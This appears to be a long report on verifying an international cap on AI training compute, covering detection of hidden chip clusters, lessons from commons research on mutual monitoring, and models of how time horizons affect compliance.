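Real signals aren't independent, because an operator who is good at avoiding one is probably good at avoiding the others. Suppose half of the hidden sites have careless operators, and each signal has a 36% chance of exposing them. The other half have careful operators, and each signal has only a 4% chance of exposing those. The average is still 20% per signal. Together, the five signals would find 89% of the careless sites but only 18% of the careful ones, or 54% overall. An investigator who assumed independence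 would overestimate the chance of finding the careful operators, who matter most.

One decision by an evader can also defeat several signals at once. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that both financial investigators and supply-chain checks depend on. Sometimes avoiding one signal creates another, as when hiding a site from satellites means hiring a specialist builder whose staff may talk.

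More signals also mean more false alarms. Suppose investigators watch 1,000 honest sites and each of the five signals wrongly flags 2% of them. About 96 honest sites would trigger at least one signal. If investigators acted only when two signals agreed, they would investigate about four honest sites, but their chance of finding a hidden site would drop from 67% to 26%, assuming the signals are independent. The right to inspect is valuable partly because it lets investigators follow up a single weak signal with little effort. The probability of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what the cheater stands to gain.

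*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is the fullest account of how to combine methods. It divides the task into four parts. Verifiers must confirm that declared jobs are what the operator claims, that those jobs follow the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. The paper then describes six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four:

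- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- power meters and similar sensors
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues class satellites, supplier records and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements to their six layers of verification, because an operator could get around them. The attempt might still alert someone in one of the six layers.

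The six layers are less independent of one another for hidden chips than for declared ones. Network taps and power sensors can't detect a cluster they aren't attached to, so those two layers rely instead on tracking each chip's chain of custody or on servers that refuse to run unapproved work. Chips with a built-in lock would cover sites nobody knows about, but someone must first find the factories and perhaps the older clusters. All three technical layers therefore depend on much the same inventory, and a mistake in it could weaken them all. The layers that rely on people depend less on that inventory and need the least new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

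The system is also meant to catch only the use of thousands of chips over several months. Five thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days, so the system might work as intended and still miss a violation of the cap that Scher and colleagues drafted.

### Companies and states

A government looking for hidden chips inside its own borders can demand sales records, search buildings, question staff under oath and punish companies that refuse. MIRI thinks some of the tools designed for treaties would be excessive at home because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. A company also has to buy chips, rent land and get electricity from others, most of whom have no reason to help it cheat.

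A state can order those suppliers to keep quiet. It may own the power company, control the customs records and threaten potential whistleblowers. If it makes its own chips, foreign customs data may not show them. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews because a state could block phone calls or messages to inspectors. The state would still have to let the interviewers in.

Nuclear inspectors can presume that a country that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation itself. When evidence is ambiguous, they suggest asking for clarification first, then moving to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns of clusters or partial penalties. These measures would put pressure on a country with a small AI industry, but they may not influence the United States or China, since either could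 leave the agreement.

Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett warns that some states might have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and be unwilling to have them tracked. Those chips would remain unaccounted for in the material balance, and rivals couldn't distinguish them from chips in a secret training cluster. Even an honest state would have trouble proving that a closed base contained nothing forbidden.

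Nuclear arms treaties offer some precedent for intrusive access. New START provided for 18 inspections a year, and the earlier START I also allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. But those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, which are easier to list in advance than chips and much harder to buy.

### Whether the task gets harder with time

Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett's August 2026 paper starts from a system like the one Scher and colleagues proposed, which limits training compute and keeps all larger clusters in monitored data centres. Barnett then asks which developments would make such a system unworkable, and whether a government could reverse them.

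The first is that the number of chips outside large data centres is growing through both smuggling and legal sales, although a small number of these centres still hold most AI computing power. Barnett stresses the absolute number of untracked chips, because a secret training run needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever its share of the world total. If 5% of two million chips are untracked, that makes 100,000. If the stock grows to ten million and the untracked share falls to 2%, the number doubles to 200,000, even though the register has become more complete. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips.

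Untracked chips become more useful over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, needs about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two years of threefold annual improvement, it could train an equally capable model in under seven months. After one year of sixtyfold improvement, it could do so in about a month. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters, which are far more numerous.

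Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the inventory would have to cover even smaller sites, because training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but a few can run the finished model. A state also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments must act before anyone trains such a model, and considers both creating one and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. Losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse, though Barnett thinks chips in hidden facilities might be recoverable with enough political support.

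Old chips wear out, which gives a government that controls new production some hope of regaining control. But this probably won't be enough if algorithms keep improving. If a fifth of a hidden stock fails every year and nobody replaces it, about a third is left after five years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could then do about 80 times as much useful training as the whole stock could at the start. Barnett's system includes restrictions on research partly for this reason, and those may be harder to verify than the number of chips.

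The recommendations for today are more modest. Governments would find existing stockpiles, crack down on smuggling, require location tracking on the next generation of chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep the manufacture of chips and chip-making equipment concentrated. Most of these measures would help enforce any of the caps under discussion, and few require a government to decide now whether to impose one. The case for urgency is less certain. Barnett admits nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and recommends acting early for that reason.

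AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about verification than Barnett. It argues that inspectors working beside staff in labs and data centres could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. That is plausible where inspectors are present, but Barnett is worried about chips in places inspectors have never been. The number of such chips may grow the longer governments wait to start a register.

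## What research on shared resources finds about users monitoring one another

Regulators would have less to do if the companies and governments bound by a compute cap monitored one another. Some fishers, herders and villagers who share a resource already do this, and researchers have studied such arrangements through case studies, laboratory games and field experiments. None of this research is about AI, so applying it to a compute cap requires arguing that the two situations are alike. The research does show how much time and money mutual monitoring takes, when it reduces overuse and how people get around it.

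### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

Fish stocks, forests and groundwater are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people from using them and that whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. In "The Tragedy of the Commons," published in *Science* in 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on everyone, so each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

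Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, an extract from her book *Governing the Commons*, presents the story as a game between two herders. (Elinor Ostrom was an American political economist who later won the Nobel prize in economics for this work.) Each herder either grazes half of what the meadow can support or overgrazes. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's:

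| | B keeps to the limit | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns one unit more by overgrazing, and the same is true for B. So both overgraze and earn nothing, although they would each have earned 10 if neither had overgrazed.

A penalty can change this. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, its effect depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine. Here that product has to be more than 1 unit, so a fine of 4 units works only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%.

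Ostrom accepted the logic of the game but not the conclusion many analysts drew from it, that only state control or private ownership could save a shared resource. The prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma can't change the rules the district attorney sets, but people who share a pasture often can change theirs, because they can meet, agree on a limit and arrange to enforce it. Ostrom's book covers groups that managed this and groups that failed.

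She also discusses the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that rational people won't act in their common interest unless the group is quite small or something forces them to. Olson left the question open for groups of intermediate size, which he defined by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by the number of members. On that view, better monitoring could make a group behave like a smaller one.

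From the cases, Ostrom drew eight features that help such arrangements last. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Commons*, a review of the field, list them in roughly these terms:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it
- rules that suit the resource
- freedom for the users to make their own rules
- monitors who are accountable to the community
- graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for repeated or serious breaches
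- a way to settle disputes
- recognition by higher authorities
- nested institutions, in which local bodies operate within larger ones

### A fishery where watching is nearly free

In the early 1970s the roughly 100 fishers of Alanya, on the coast of Turkey, competed for the best fishing spots and sometimes fought over them. Many worked in boats with a crew of two or three. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade developing a better system by trial and error.

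Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence, including those outside the cooperative. They also list every usable fishing spot, spaced so that the nets at one don't block fish from reaching the next, and draw lots for starting spots. From September to January each fisher moves one spot east every day, and from January to May one spot west. The direction changes when the fish's migration does, so everyone gets an equal chance at them.

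Ostrom points out that this rotation also leads the fishers to monitor one another. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will almost certainly be there early in the morning, so anyone who tries to take the spot out of turn will meet the person who loses most from it. That person will defend the spot, by force if necessary, and the other fishers will support them because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. There have been few breaches, and the fishers have settled them easily in the local coffeehouse.

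Nobody has to watch the poor spots, because a fisher who used one out of turn would gain little. The fisher assigned to a poor spot might stay at home and leave it unobserved, but the rotation still puts observers at the spots where cheating is worthwhile.

Farmers who take turns at an irrigation channel can watch each other in a similar way. The farmer whose turn is next has a reason to be at the gate on time and will see whether the current user closes it, so neither has to make a special trip to check on the other.

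The state has a small role at Alanya. National legislation gives such cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and once a year the fishers deposit the signed list with the mayor and the local police. Ostrom doubts that officials could have designed the system, because mapping the spots took detailed knowledge that comes from fishing there.

Alanya is an easy case for mutual monitoring, though, because a breach has one obvious victim, who is at the scene and immediately loses a day's catch. On Hardin's pasture, all the herders share the damage from an extra cow, and it appears months later, so no single herder has much reason to keep watch.

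### Who pays when watching isn't free

Monitoring a shared resource can involve the same conflict between individual and group interests that it is meant to solve. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and one of them could prevent some overgrazing by spending a day on watch. The watcher gives up 3 units of value by spending the day this way, and the healthier pasture is worth 1 unit to each herder. The group has a net gain of 7 units, but the watcher has a net loss of 2, so each herder would prefer someone else to keep watch.

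Alanya's fishers avoid this problem because they observe one another in the course of fishing. Another solution is for users to pay a monitor together. Ostrom describes a game in which herders write their own contract and pay for its enforcement. If an enforcer cost 4 units a season, the two herders could each pay 2 and keep 8, instead of the zero they get by overgrazing. They could also agree that the contract takes effect only if both sign, so that neither has to pay for enforcement alone.

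Ostrom acknowledges that this arrangement can fail. The herders may misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed, their monitoring may break down, or the enforcer may not act as promised.

Outsiders can also pay for monitoring, as they did in the later field experiments on community monitoring. In Liberia, a local organisation recruited residents to patrol their forests for roughly $1,200 per community per year, according to Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021), in *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia*. They consider this an upper bound on the cost of adding a community, because the study deliberately used villages that were far apart.

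### Why penalties start small

*Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes a range of sanctions in Ugandan villages that manage their own forests. Households scold neighbours who break the rules, or report them to the village head or the forest-management organisation. Less often, they go to the National Forest Authority, which can confiscate forest products and impose fines or imprisonment.

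Starting with a scolding may suit neighbours better than the approach in Kaplow and Shavell's model, which sets the penalty for lying as high as possible so that the authority needs fewer inspections. The model assumes that the authority always imposes the penalty when it finds a breach, but neighbours may hesitate to ruin a family over a few branches, particularly when the breach could have been a mistake. If they impose a fine of 10 units in only one case out of ten, the average penalty for a breach they discover is 1 unit. A fine of 2 units that they always impose doubles that average, so it should deter more.

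Users who have a say in the penalties may also be more willing to apply them. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment in which university students foraged for a shared resource in a simulation. The researchers varied whether and when the students could talk, punish one another or receive guidance based on Ostrom's ideas about restorative justice. They concluded that this guidance helps inexperienced groups design wiser enforcement systems.

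### Talk and sanctions in the laboratory

Field cases can't easily separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of enforcing it, because groups that have one usually have the other. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, tried to do so in the laboratory. (The covenant is the agreement and the sword is the power to punish those who break it.) They created a setting that imitates the decisions people face when they share a resource, and then changed what the participants were allowed to do:

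| Treatment | Can participants talk? | Can they sanction one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication alone | Once or repeatedly, depending on the group | No |
| Sanctioning alone | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The right measure of success is the net yield, which is what the group earns from the resource minus what it loses to punishment. In an invented example, a group could earn 100 units if everyone held back, but earns only 30 because nobody does. Once members can fine one another, they take less and earn 60. If they lose 40 of that to fines and the cost of imposing them, they end up with 20, less than they had before they could punish anyone. If they had reached 60 by talking instead, they would have kept all of it.

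Ostrom and her co-authors concluded that people can enforce promises among themselves. They were testing the view that people can't make credible promises without an outside authority to enforce them.

Later experiments also found that communication greatly reduces harvesting. According to Eisenbarth and colleagues, its effect in some studies matched that of imperfectly enforced outside rules, and in one case exceeded it. The effect was larger when participants had full information about the resource and how much others were taking. Monitoring and communication may therefore reinforce each other, since an agreement is easier to discuss and keep when everyone knows who has followed it.

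In these experiments, though, the participants had nowhere to harvest out of sight. Villagers do, and this turned out to matter in Uganda.

### Six field experiments

For decades, most of the field evidence came from communities that had chosen to monitor. In the research brief *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit explains that this is a problem because these communities may differ from others in ways that also protect the resource. For example, villagers who trust one another may find it easier both to organise patrols and to leave trees standing.

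Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, therefore introduced monitoring at random. They coordinated trials in six countries, with 400 communities that received a monitoring programme and 347 that didn't:

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
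| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The programmes lasted 12 to 15 months. Community members learned to measure the state of the resource, were paid to do it and reported what they found to their neighbours and, in most places, to whoever managed the resource. The researchers measured the outcome separately, using satellite images of forests, water quality tests or the electricity that wells used for pumping.

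This is only partly self-monitoring. The monitors came from the community, but an outside organisation trained and paid them. The people they watched didn't control the monitors' pay, much as in Gujarat's reformed audit system.

Outsiders can evidently get such a scheme started. Purohit reports that in five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities monitored in every quarter of the year. On average across the six, use of the resource fell and users became more satisfied and better informed, though Slough and colleagues call all of these effects modest. Use fell most where overuse was most acute. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's norms against damaging the resource or on their willingness to help protect it, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

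The average is the best available test of whether monitoring helps when someone introduces it from outside. It can show an effect that the individual trials miss. Suppose monitoring reduced use everywhere by a tenth of a standard deviation, and each trial measured its result with a standard error of the same size. (Both numbers are invented.) No single trial could tell the effect from zero. The average of the six would have a standard error of

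$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.04$$

and the effect would stand out clearly. The separate trials are more useful for finding out how monitoring succeeds or fails.

### Uganda: cutting moves out of sight

Eisenbarth and colleagues ran the Ugandan trial in 110 villages that already had most of the features on Ostrom's list, including clear forest boundaries, sanctions and ways to settle disputes. The villages lacked community monitoring. Outsiders did most of the patrolling, and residents volunteered as monitors in only 8% of villages. The trial could therefore test what happens when a village with most of the other features adds community monitoring.

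The programme paid six people in each village to walk set paths into the forest every month and record cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal production. They presented the results at village meetings and on a poster. They did most of the required work, reporting nine times a year on average. In the monitored villages, 74% of households said somebody measured the forest, compared with 28% in the other villages.

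Overall forest use didn't detectably change. Satellite images suggest that trees disappeared from 0.2% of the monitored area, half the rate in the control villages, but the evidence for this difference is weak and it amounts to only 450 square metres per village. Forest loss was about 0.7 percentage points higher in the less closely monitored forest beside the same villages, and about 1.8 points higher beside neighbouring villages that weren't in the study. These increases total 12,600 square metres per village, 28 times as much as the monitors may have saved.

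A good part of that figure comes from two villages whose neighbours had extremely high losses. Without those villages, the overall increase is much smaller. If the calculation also covers private land around people's homes, the overall effect is close to zero. The trial is therefore weak evidence that monitoring increased forest loss, but it gives good reason to doubt that monitoring saved any forest.

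Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute at least part of the shift to fear of sanctions. The official rules hadn't changed, and people's views about breaking them had barely changed. But residents who attended forest meetings were more likely than others to think that their neighbours would notice a breach and that a penalty would follow. People who go to such meetings may already have been stricter, so the comparison doesn't prove that the meetings caused the difference. Residents of the neighbouring villages may also have started to cut more themselves.

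The monitors were unlikely to catch anyone in the act. A patrol that goes out once a month is in the forest on about 3% of days. In the two-herder game, a 3% chance of detection would require a fine of more than 30 units to deter cheating, three times what a law-abiding herder earns in a season. Monitors can count the stumps later, but they can't tell from a stump who cut the tree. At Alanya, by contrast, someone who cheats by taking a good fishing spot will almost certainly meet the person assigned to it.

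Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest monitoring a wider area, or keeping residents from predicting which parts nobody is watching. Under a compute cap, training on undeclared chips would be the equivalent of cutting elsewhere.

### When users don't want to use less

In Liberia the programme improved how villages ran their forests but didn't reduce cutting. In each community the village chief nominated four monitors, who went on three patrols during the year and reported to public meetings. More than 70% of the people surveyed there said they had been to such a meeting and learned something new. Households took a larger part in making the rules, and chiefs reported closer scrutiny. Households also said they received more of the benefits when outsiders logged in the community's forest.

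Christensen and colleagues explain the lack of conservation by what residents wanted. Only about a quarter of households in the control villages used the forest for private business, and only 4% had seen households in conflict over it during the past year. The researchers had expected households to be overusing the forest at one another's expense, as Hardin's herders do. The main problem was instead that chiefs decided who could log and who got the money, with little scrutiny.

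Nearly all households thought protecting the environment was important, even if some jobs were lost. Yet roughly 30% wanted more small-scale logging, private farms or commercial concessions in the forest. Giving residents more influence therefore didn't produce a majority for conservation. Christensen and colleagues conclude that people would need compensation for using the forest less.

Mutual monitoring helps users enforce a restriction they want others to follow. If they think the restriction does them more harm than good, better information about one another won't make them enforce it.

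*Satellite based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* (2021) describes how monitors in forest communities received monthly alerts from a national satellite system and were paid to investigate them on foot. The alerts showed them where to go, which should make patrols cheaper and more likely to find something. However, these communities were guarding their forests against outsiders, which is a different task from enforcing a limit on one's neighbours, so the trial provides less evidence about mutual restraint.

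Brazil was the country where monitoring failed to take hold. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities took it up, despite careful preparation. Groundwater is hard to observe, and communities were less likely to monitor it if their leaders or residents were hard to coordinate. Purohit adds that the partner organisations had a weaker local presence and that some communities couldn't use the measuring equipment. Paying monitors may not be enough when they have trouble measuring the resource.

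### How far the evidence goes

The case studies explain well how an arrangement works, but they are weak evidence that it causes the resource to survive. Suppose 70% of villages monitor their forests, and monitoring makes no difference to whether a forest lasts. A researcher who visits only surviving forests will find monitors in 70% of them and may conclude that monitoring is important, although 70% of the ruined forests had monitors too. Ostrom reduced this risk by including failures, but trust, leadership or good soil could still explain both the monitoring and the healthy forest.

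Comparisons across many communities have the same weakness. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite two of them, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) and Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), as showing that local enforcement matters for the success of community forests. Their own trial also suggests that a study measuring only a community's own forest may miss trees that its members cut elsewhere.

The number of possible causes makes evidence from case studies harder to interpret. Ferraro and Agrawal (2021), in *Synthesizing evidence in sustainability science through harmonized experiments*, count more than a dozen institutional features that researchers have proposed since Ostrom's book. Twelve features that are each present or absent can combine in 4,096 ways, far more than any collection of case studies covers. Agrawal and colleagues add that studies define and measure the features differently, so their results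 are hard to combine.

Critics also argued from the start that Ostrom's list left out politics, culture and justice. She accepted that many other factors matter and later built a broader framework that included scores of them. Agrawal and colleagues recommend treating her eight features as only a first step, but still consider participation, monitoring and sanctions particularly important among the local factors.

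Community management as a whole also has mixed outcomes. Bowler, Buyung-Ali and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on community-managed forests and found that community management was associated with denser tree cover, but not with other measures of global environmental benefit.

The field experiments address the selection problem but have limits. They lasted little more than a year, which may be too short for norms to change. They also tested only one feature from Ostrom's list at a time. In her successful cases, users had often designed the rules, monitoring and penalties together, so testing paid monitors under someone else's rules may understate what a complete system designed by users can do. According to Eisenbarth and colleagues' reading of a 2010 review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, the essential part of Ostrom's monitoring principle is that the monitors belong to the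 community or answer to it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small communities whose members deal with one another in many ways. A fisher who cheats a neighbor may meet that neighbor at the coffeehouse in the evening and need their help with a broken engine next month. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such repeated dealings encourage cooperation by making a good reputation valuable. Large resources that cross borders are much harder to govern, partly because states insist on their sovereignty.

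Together, the studies suggest four conditions under which users can hold one another to a limit. The evidence for the second comes mainly from case studies, while the field experiments are more directly relevant to the other three.

- Observation is cheap and identifies the person responsible. Alanya's fishers had this, whereas Uganda's monitors could count stumps but rarely knew who had cut the trees.
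- The users are few, and they expect to keep dealing with one another. How much they value the future matters as well as how long they stay.
- Depletion hurts all of them, so they want the limit to hold. In the Liberian villages many residents wanted more logging, and monitoring didn't reduce it.
- The users accept the penalties and are willing to impose them, and an offender can't easily avoid them by moving to a place that nobody watches.

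## How time horizons affect compliance

A company that keeps to a compute cap gives up a more capable model now for whatever benefits the cap brings later, such as rivals also holding back. Costello and Kaffine (2008), in *Natural resource use with limited-tenure property rights*, call a fisher's choice to catch less this year "fundamentally an investment decision", and the same reasoning applies to complying with a cap.

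Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, varied the timing of payoffs in a laboratory game. Participants cooperated substantially less when only the benefits of cooperation were delayed, and more when only the costs were delayed. This was partly due to impatience, but the timing also changed how much cooperation participants expected from others and how willing they were to match it.

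### The return on keeping to a cap

Suppose a company earns $c$ a year while a cap holds and $r$ a year after it collapses. Cheating gives the company a one-time gain of $g$. Auditors detect the cheating with probability $p$, in which case the cap collapses from the next year on. The company's discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much it values next year's payoff relative to this year's. At $\delta = 0.9$, 100 dollars next year is worth 90 dollars now.

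If the cap collapses, the company loses $c - r$ every year from next year on. Those losses are worth $(c-r)(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots)$ today, and the sum in the second bracket equals $\delta/(1-\delta)$. The company complies if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

$$\frac{\delta\,p\,(c-r)}{1-\delta} \ge g$$

With the invented values $c = 10$, $r = 6$, $g = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, the company complies if its discount factor is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. If auditors always detect cheating, the threshold falls to 5/9, or about 0.56.

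Rearranging the condition shows what kind of investment this is:

$$\frac{p\,(c-r)}{g} \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

The left side is the yearly return on restraint. The company gives up 5 now to avoid an expected loss of 2 a year, which is a 40% return. The right side is the minimum return the company requires to wait for its money.

| Chance of detection | Yearly return on restraint | Lowest discount factor at which the company complies |
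|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.93 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.56 |

Better monitoring can therefore partly replace patience. A regulator can't do much about how far ahead a company's investors look, but it can hire more auditors. But even perfect detection won't deter a company whose discount factor is below 0.56. Monitoring also achieves less when the company gets little from the cap. If it would earn 9 a year without the cap instead of 6, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 to comply, even when auditors catch every violation.

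Detection also has to come quickly. Suppose auditors always catch a cheat, but only after two years, and the company gains 5 in each of those years. The required discount factor rises from 0.56 to 0.75, so certain detection after two years is a slightly weaker deterrent than a 50% chance of detection after one year.

The threat to abandon the cap may also be hard to believe, since the other companies would lose too if it collapsed and might prefer to forgive the cheater. A fine avoids this problem. If the company must pay as soon as auditors catch it, a large enough fine deters even a company that doesn't care about next year.

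### Do patient people take less?

The discount factor in this condition combines several things that research on shared resources treats separately, including personal patience. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, studied patience among Brazilian fishers who got most or all of their income from open fishing grounds. They measured the fishers' patience and cooperativeness in laboratory tasks, then compared the results with the hole size of the nets the fishers used at work, since nets with smaller holes catch more young fish. Fishers who were more patient or more cooperative in the laboratory exploited the resource less. According to the working-paper version, *Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2008), patience did not predict cooperation in a single-round laboratory game, which makes sense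 because such a game has no later rounds for patient players to care about.

A study in Zanzibar found the opposite, that patient fishers took more fish than impatient ones when the money from conserving fish was delayed. *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior* (Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues, 2016) measured patience by having fishers choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one two weeks later, and analysed the 188 whose choices were consistent. The fishers also played a five-round game in groups of six, in which each decided how much to take from a common fishery. In one version, the money from conserving fish arrived 14 days late, as the benefits of restraint do in real fishing. In that version, the estimated gap between a completely patient fisher and a completely impatient one was about a fifth of the maximum catch.

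Outside the game, fishers who were especially drawn to immediate payments earned less per hour at sea, which Javaid and colleagues treat as a sign that they extracted less. Income per hour is a rough measure of extraction because it also reflects skill and equipment. But equipment may be part of the explanation, because impatient fishers invest less in fishing capacity. Patience can therefore make people want to conserve a resource and also lead them to build the means to exhaust it. The same could be true of AI investors who are willing to wait years for a data centre to pay off.

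The two studies differ in setting as well as in how they measured patience. Javaid and colleagues describe the Brazilian case as a weak form of private property, in which a fisher who holds back is more likely to catch the same fish later. Fehr and Leibbrandt call the same case open access. If Javaid and colleagues are right, patience may reduce overuse mainly where people can expect to keep what they save.

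None of the measured discount factors should be used in calculations about companies. The Zanzibar fishers had an average factor of 0.63 over two weeks. If they discounted every fortnight at that rate, $1 million a year from now would be worth about $6 to them today, which is implausible. *Time preferences and the management of coral reef fisheries* (Johnson and Saunders, 2014) reports averages of 0.82 for 153 fishers and 0.91 for 197 scuba divers on two Caribbean islands. Such figures are useful for comparing groups who faced the same choices, but the return a company's investors require is a better guide to its discount factor. A required return of 15% a year corresponds to a factor of 0.87, well above the 0.71 in the example. If that return is typical, impatience alone won't make a company break a cap.

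### Whether the benefit will still be theirs

Ownership removes the conflict between a resource's users, but even a patient owner may deplete the resource if it grows more slowly than other investments. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in 1973, and Costello and Kaffine rely on his result. Suppose a fish stock is worth $100 million and grows by 2% a year, while the bank pays 5%. After ten years the fish would be worth $122 million and the money in the bank $163 million. Ignoring the rising cost of catching the last few fish, an owner who cares only about profit will sell them all now.

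Costello and Kaffine modeled a fisher who holds exclusive rights for a fixed number of years. If enough fish remain at the end, the government renews the rights with some probability, and if too few remain, the rights expire. The fisher can conserve the stock and hope for renewal, or catch as much as is profitable before the term ends.

They applied the model to lobster and abalone in Baja California, Mexico, where the same fishing cooperatives hold 20-year rights to both. With a discount factor of 0.97, the results are:

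| | Spiny lobster | Abalone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth rate | 34% | 6% |
| Chance of renewal needed with 20-year rights | 31% | 82% |
| Chance below which no length of tenure is enough | 17% | 68% |
| Chance above which any length is enough | 87% | 99% |

If the discount factor falls to 0.95, abalone fishers need a 96% chance of renewal. The lobster fishery has done well under this system, while legal catches of abalone have fallen. Costello and Kaffine call this "loosely consistent" with their model, which seems right because they compared only two species and didn't measure what the fishers believed about renewal. Other differences between the species could also explain the decline.

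In the model, a fisher who plans to exhaust the stock behaves exactly like a careful one until the last year. Several years of compliance are therefore weak evidence about what a company will do when it expects a cap to end. A stricter target can also backfire in the model, because a fisher who finds renewal too costly will stop trying to earn it. A very low compute cap has a similar risk, since it increases the gain from cheating. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, likewise argue that a government must allow for the incentive to cheat when it sets a harvest limit.

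A company under a compute cap has to guess whether the cap will last. If it expects the next president to revoke the cap, as Trump revoked the American reporting threshold, it has less reason to protect the cap by complying. Laws and treaties are harder to reverse than executive orders, so they may improve compliance even without more inspectors.

The benefits of restraint may also go to someone else. Quérou, Tomini and Costello (2022), in *Limited-Tenure Concessions for Collective Goods*, extended the analysis to fish and water that move between several users. They found that whether time-limited rights lead to the best outcome for the group depends largely on the length of tenure and the amount of movement. A company faces a similar problem to a fisher whose fish swim into the next concession if its restraint mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

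### How long the parties expect to deal with each other

If everyone knows which round of a game is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, because the others can't retaliate later. Players can foresee this, so the threat to stop cooperating in the last round doesn't deter anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Contracting and the Commons*, a chapter on Ostrom's work, concludes that games with a preset number of rounds need outside enforcement, whereas endless ones can have several stable outcomes.

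Most real arrangements end at an uncertain time. If a cap has a 20% chance each year of ending for unrelated reasons, the company multiplies its discount factor by 0.8. A company with a factor of 0.87 then behaves as if its factor were 0.70, just below the level required in the example at 50% detection.

Experimenters make the end of a game uncertain by using a random draw after each round to decide whether it continues. With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from many prisoner's dilemma experiments of this kind. It finds that people cooperate more when the future matters enough for cooperation to be a stable outcome, but most people may refuse to cooperate even then. Cooperation becomes common only when it remains a good choice for someone who is unsure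 what the other player will do.

Doubt about whether a rival will comply can greatly increase how much a company must value future earnings to comply itself. Suppose that auditors always catch cheating and that a company earns only 2, instead of 10, in a year when it complies and its rival cheats. If the company is sure its rival will comply, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.56 to comply. If it thinks the rival is as likely to cheat from the start as to comply until someone cheats, it needs at least 0.69. Early inspections with published results could reduce this doubt as well as deter violations.

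Compliance also depends on who is in the group. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* presents a model in which fast regrowth removes the conflict and slow regrowth leads to depletion. In the laboratory, however, groups with fast regrowth protected the resource only if enough members had shown before the game that they would follow a costly rule. In a model by Joosten (2011), the less patient of two users exploits the more patient one if the difference in patience is large enough. If one AI company can wait ten years for a return and another must show results in two, the first might keep to a cap that it knows the second is exceeding, because the first has more to lose from a collapse.

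### Language models sharing an energy reserve

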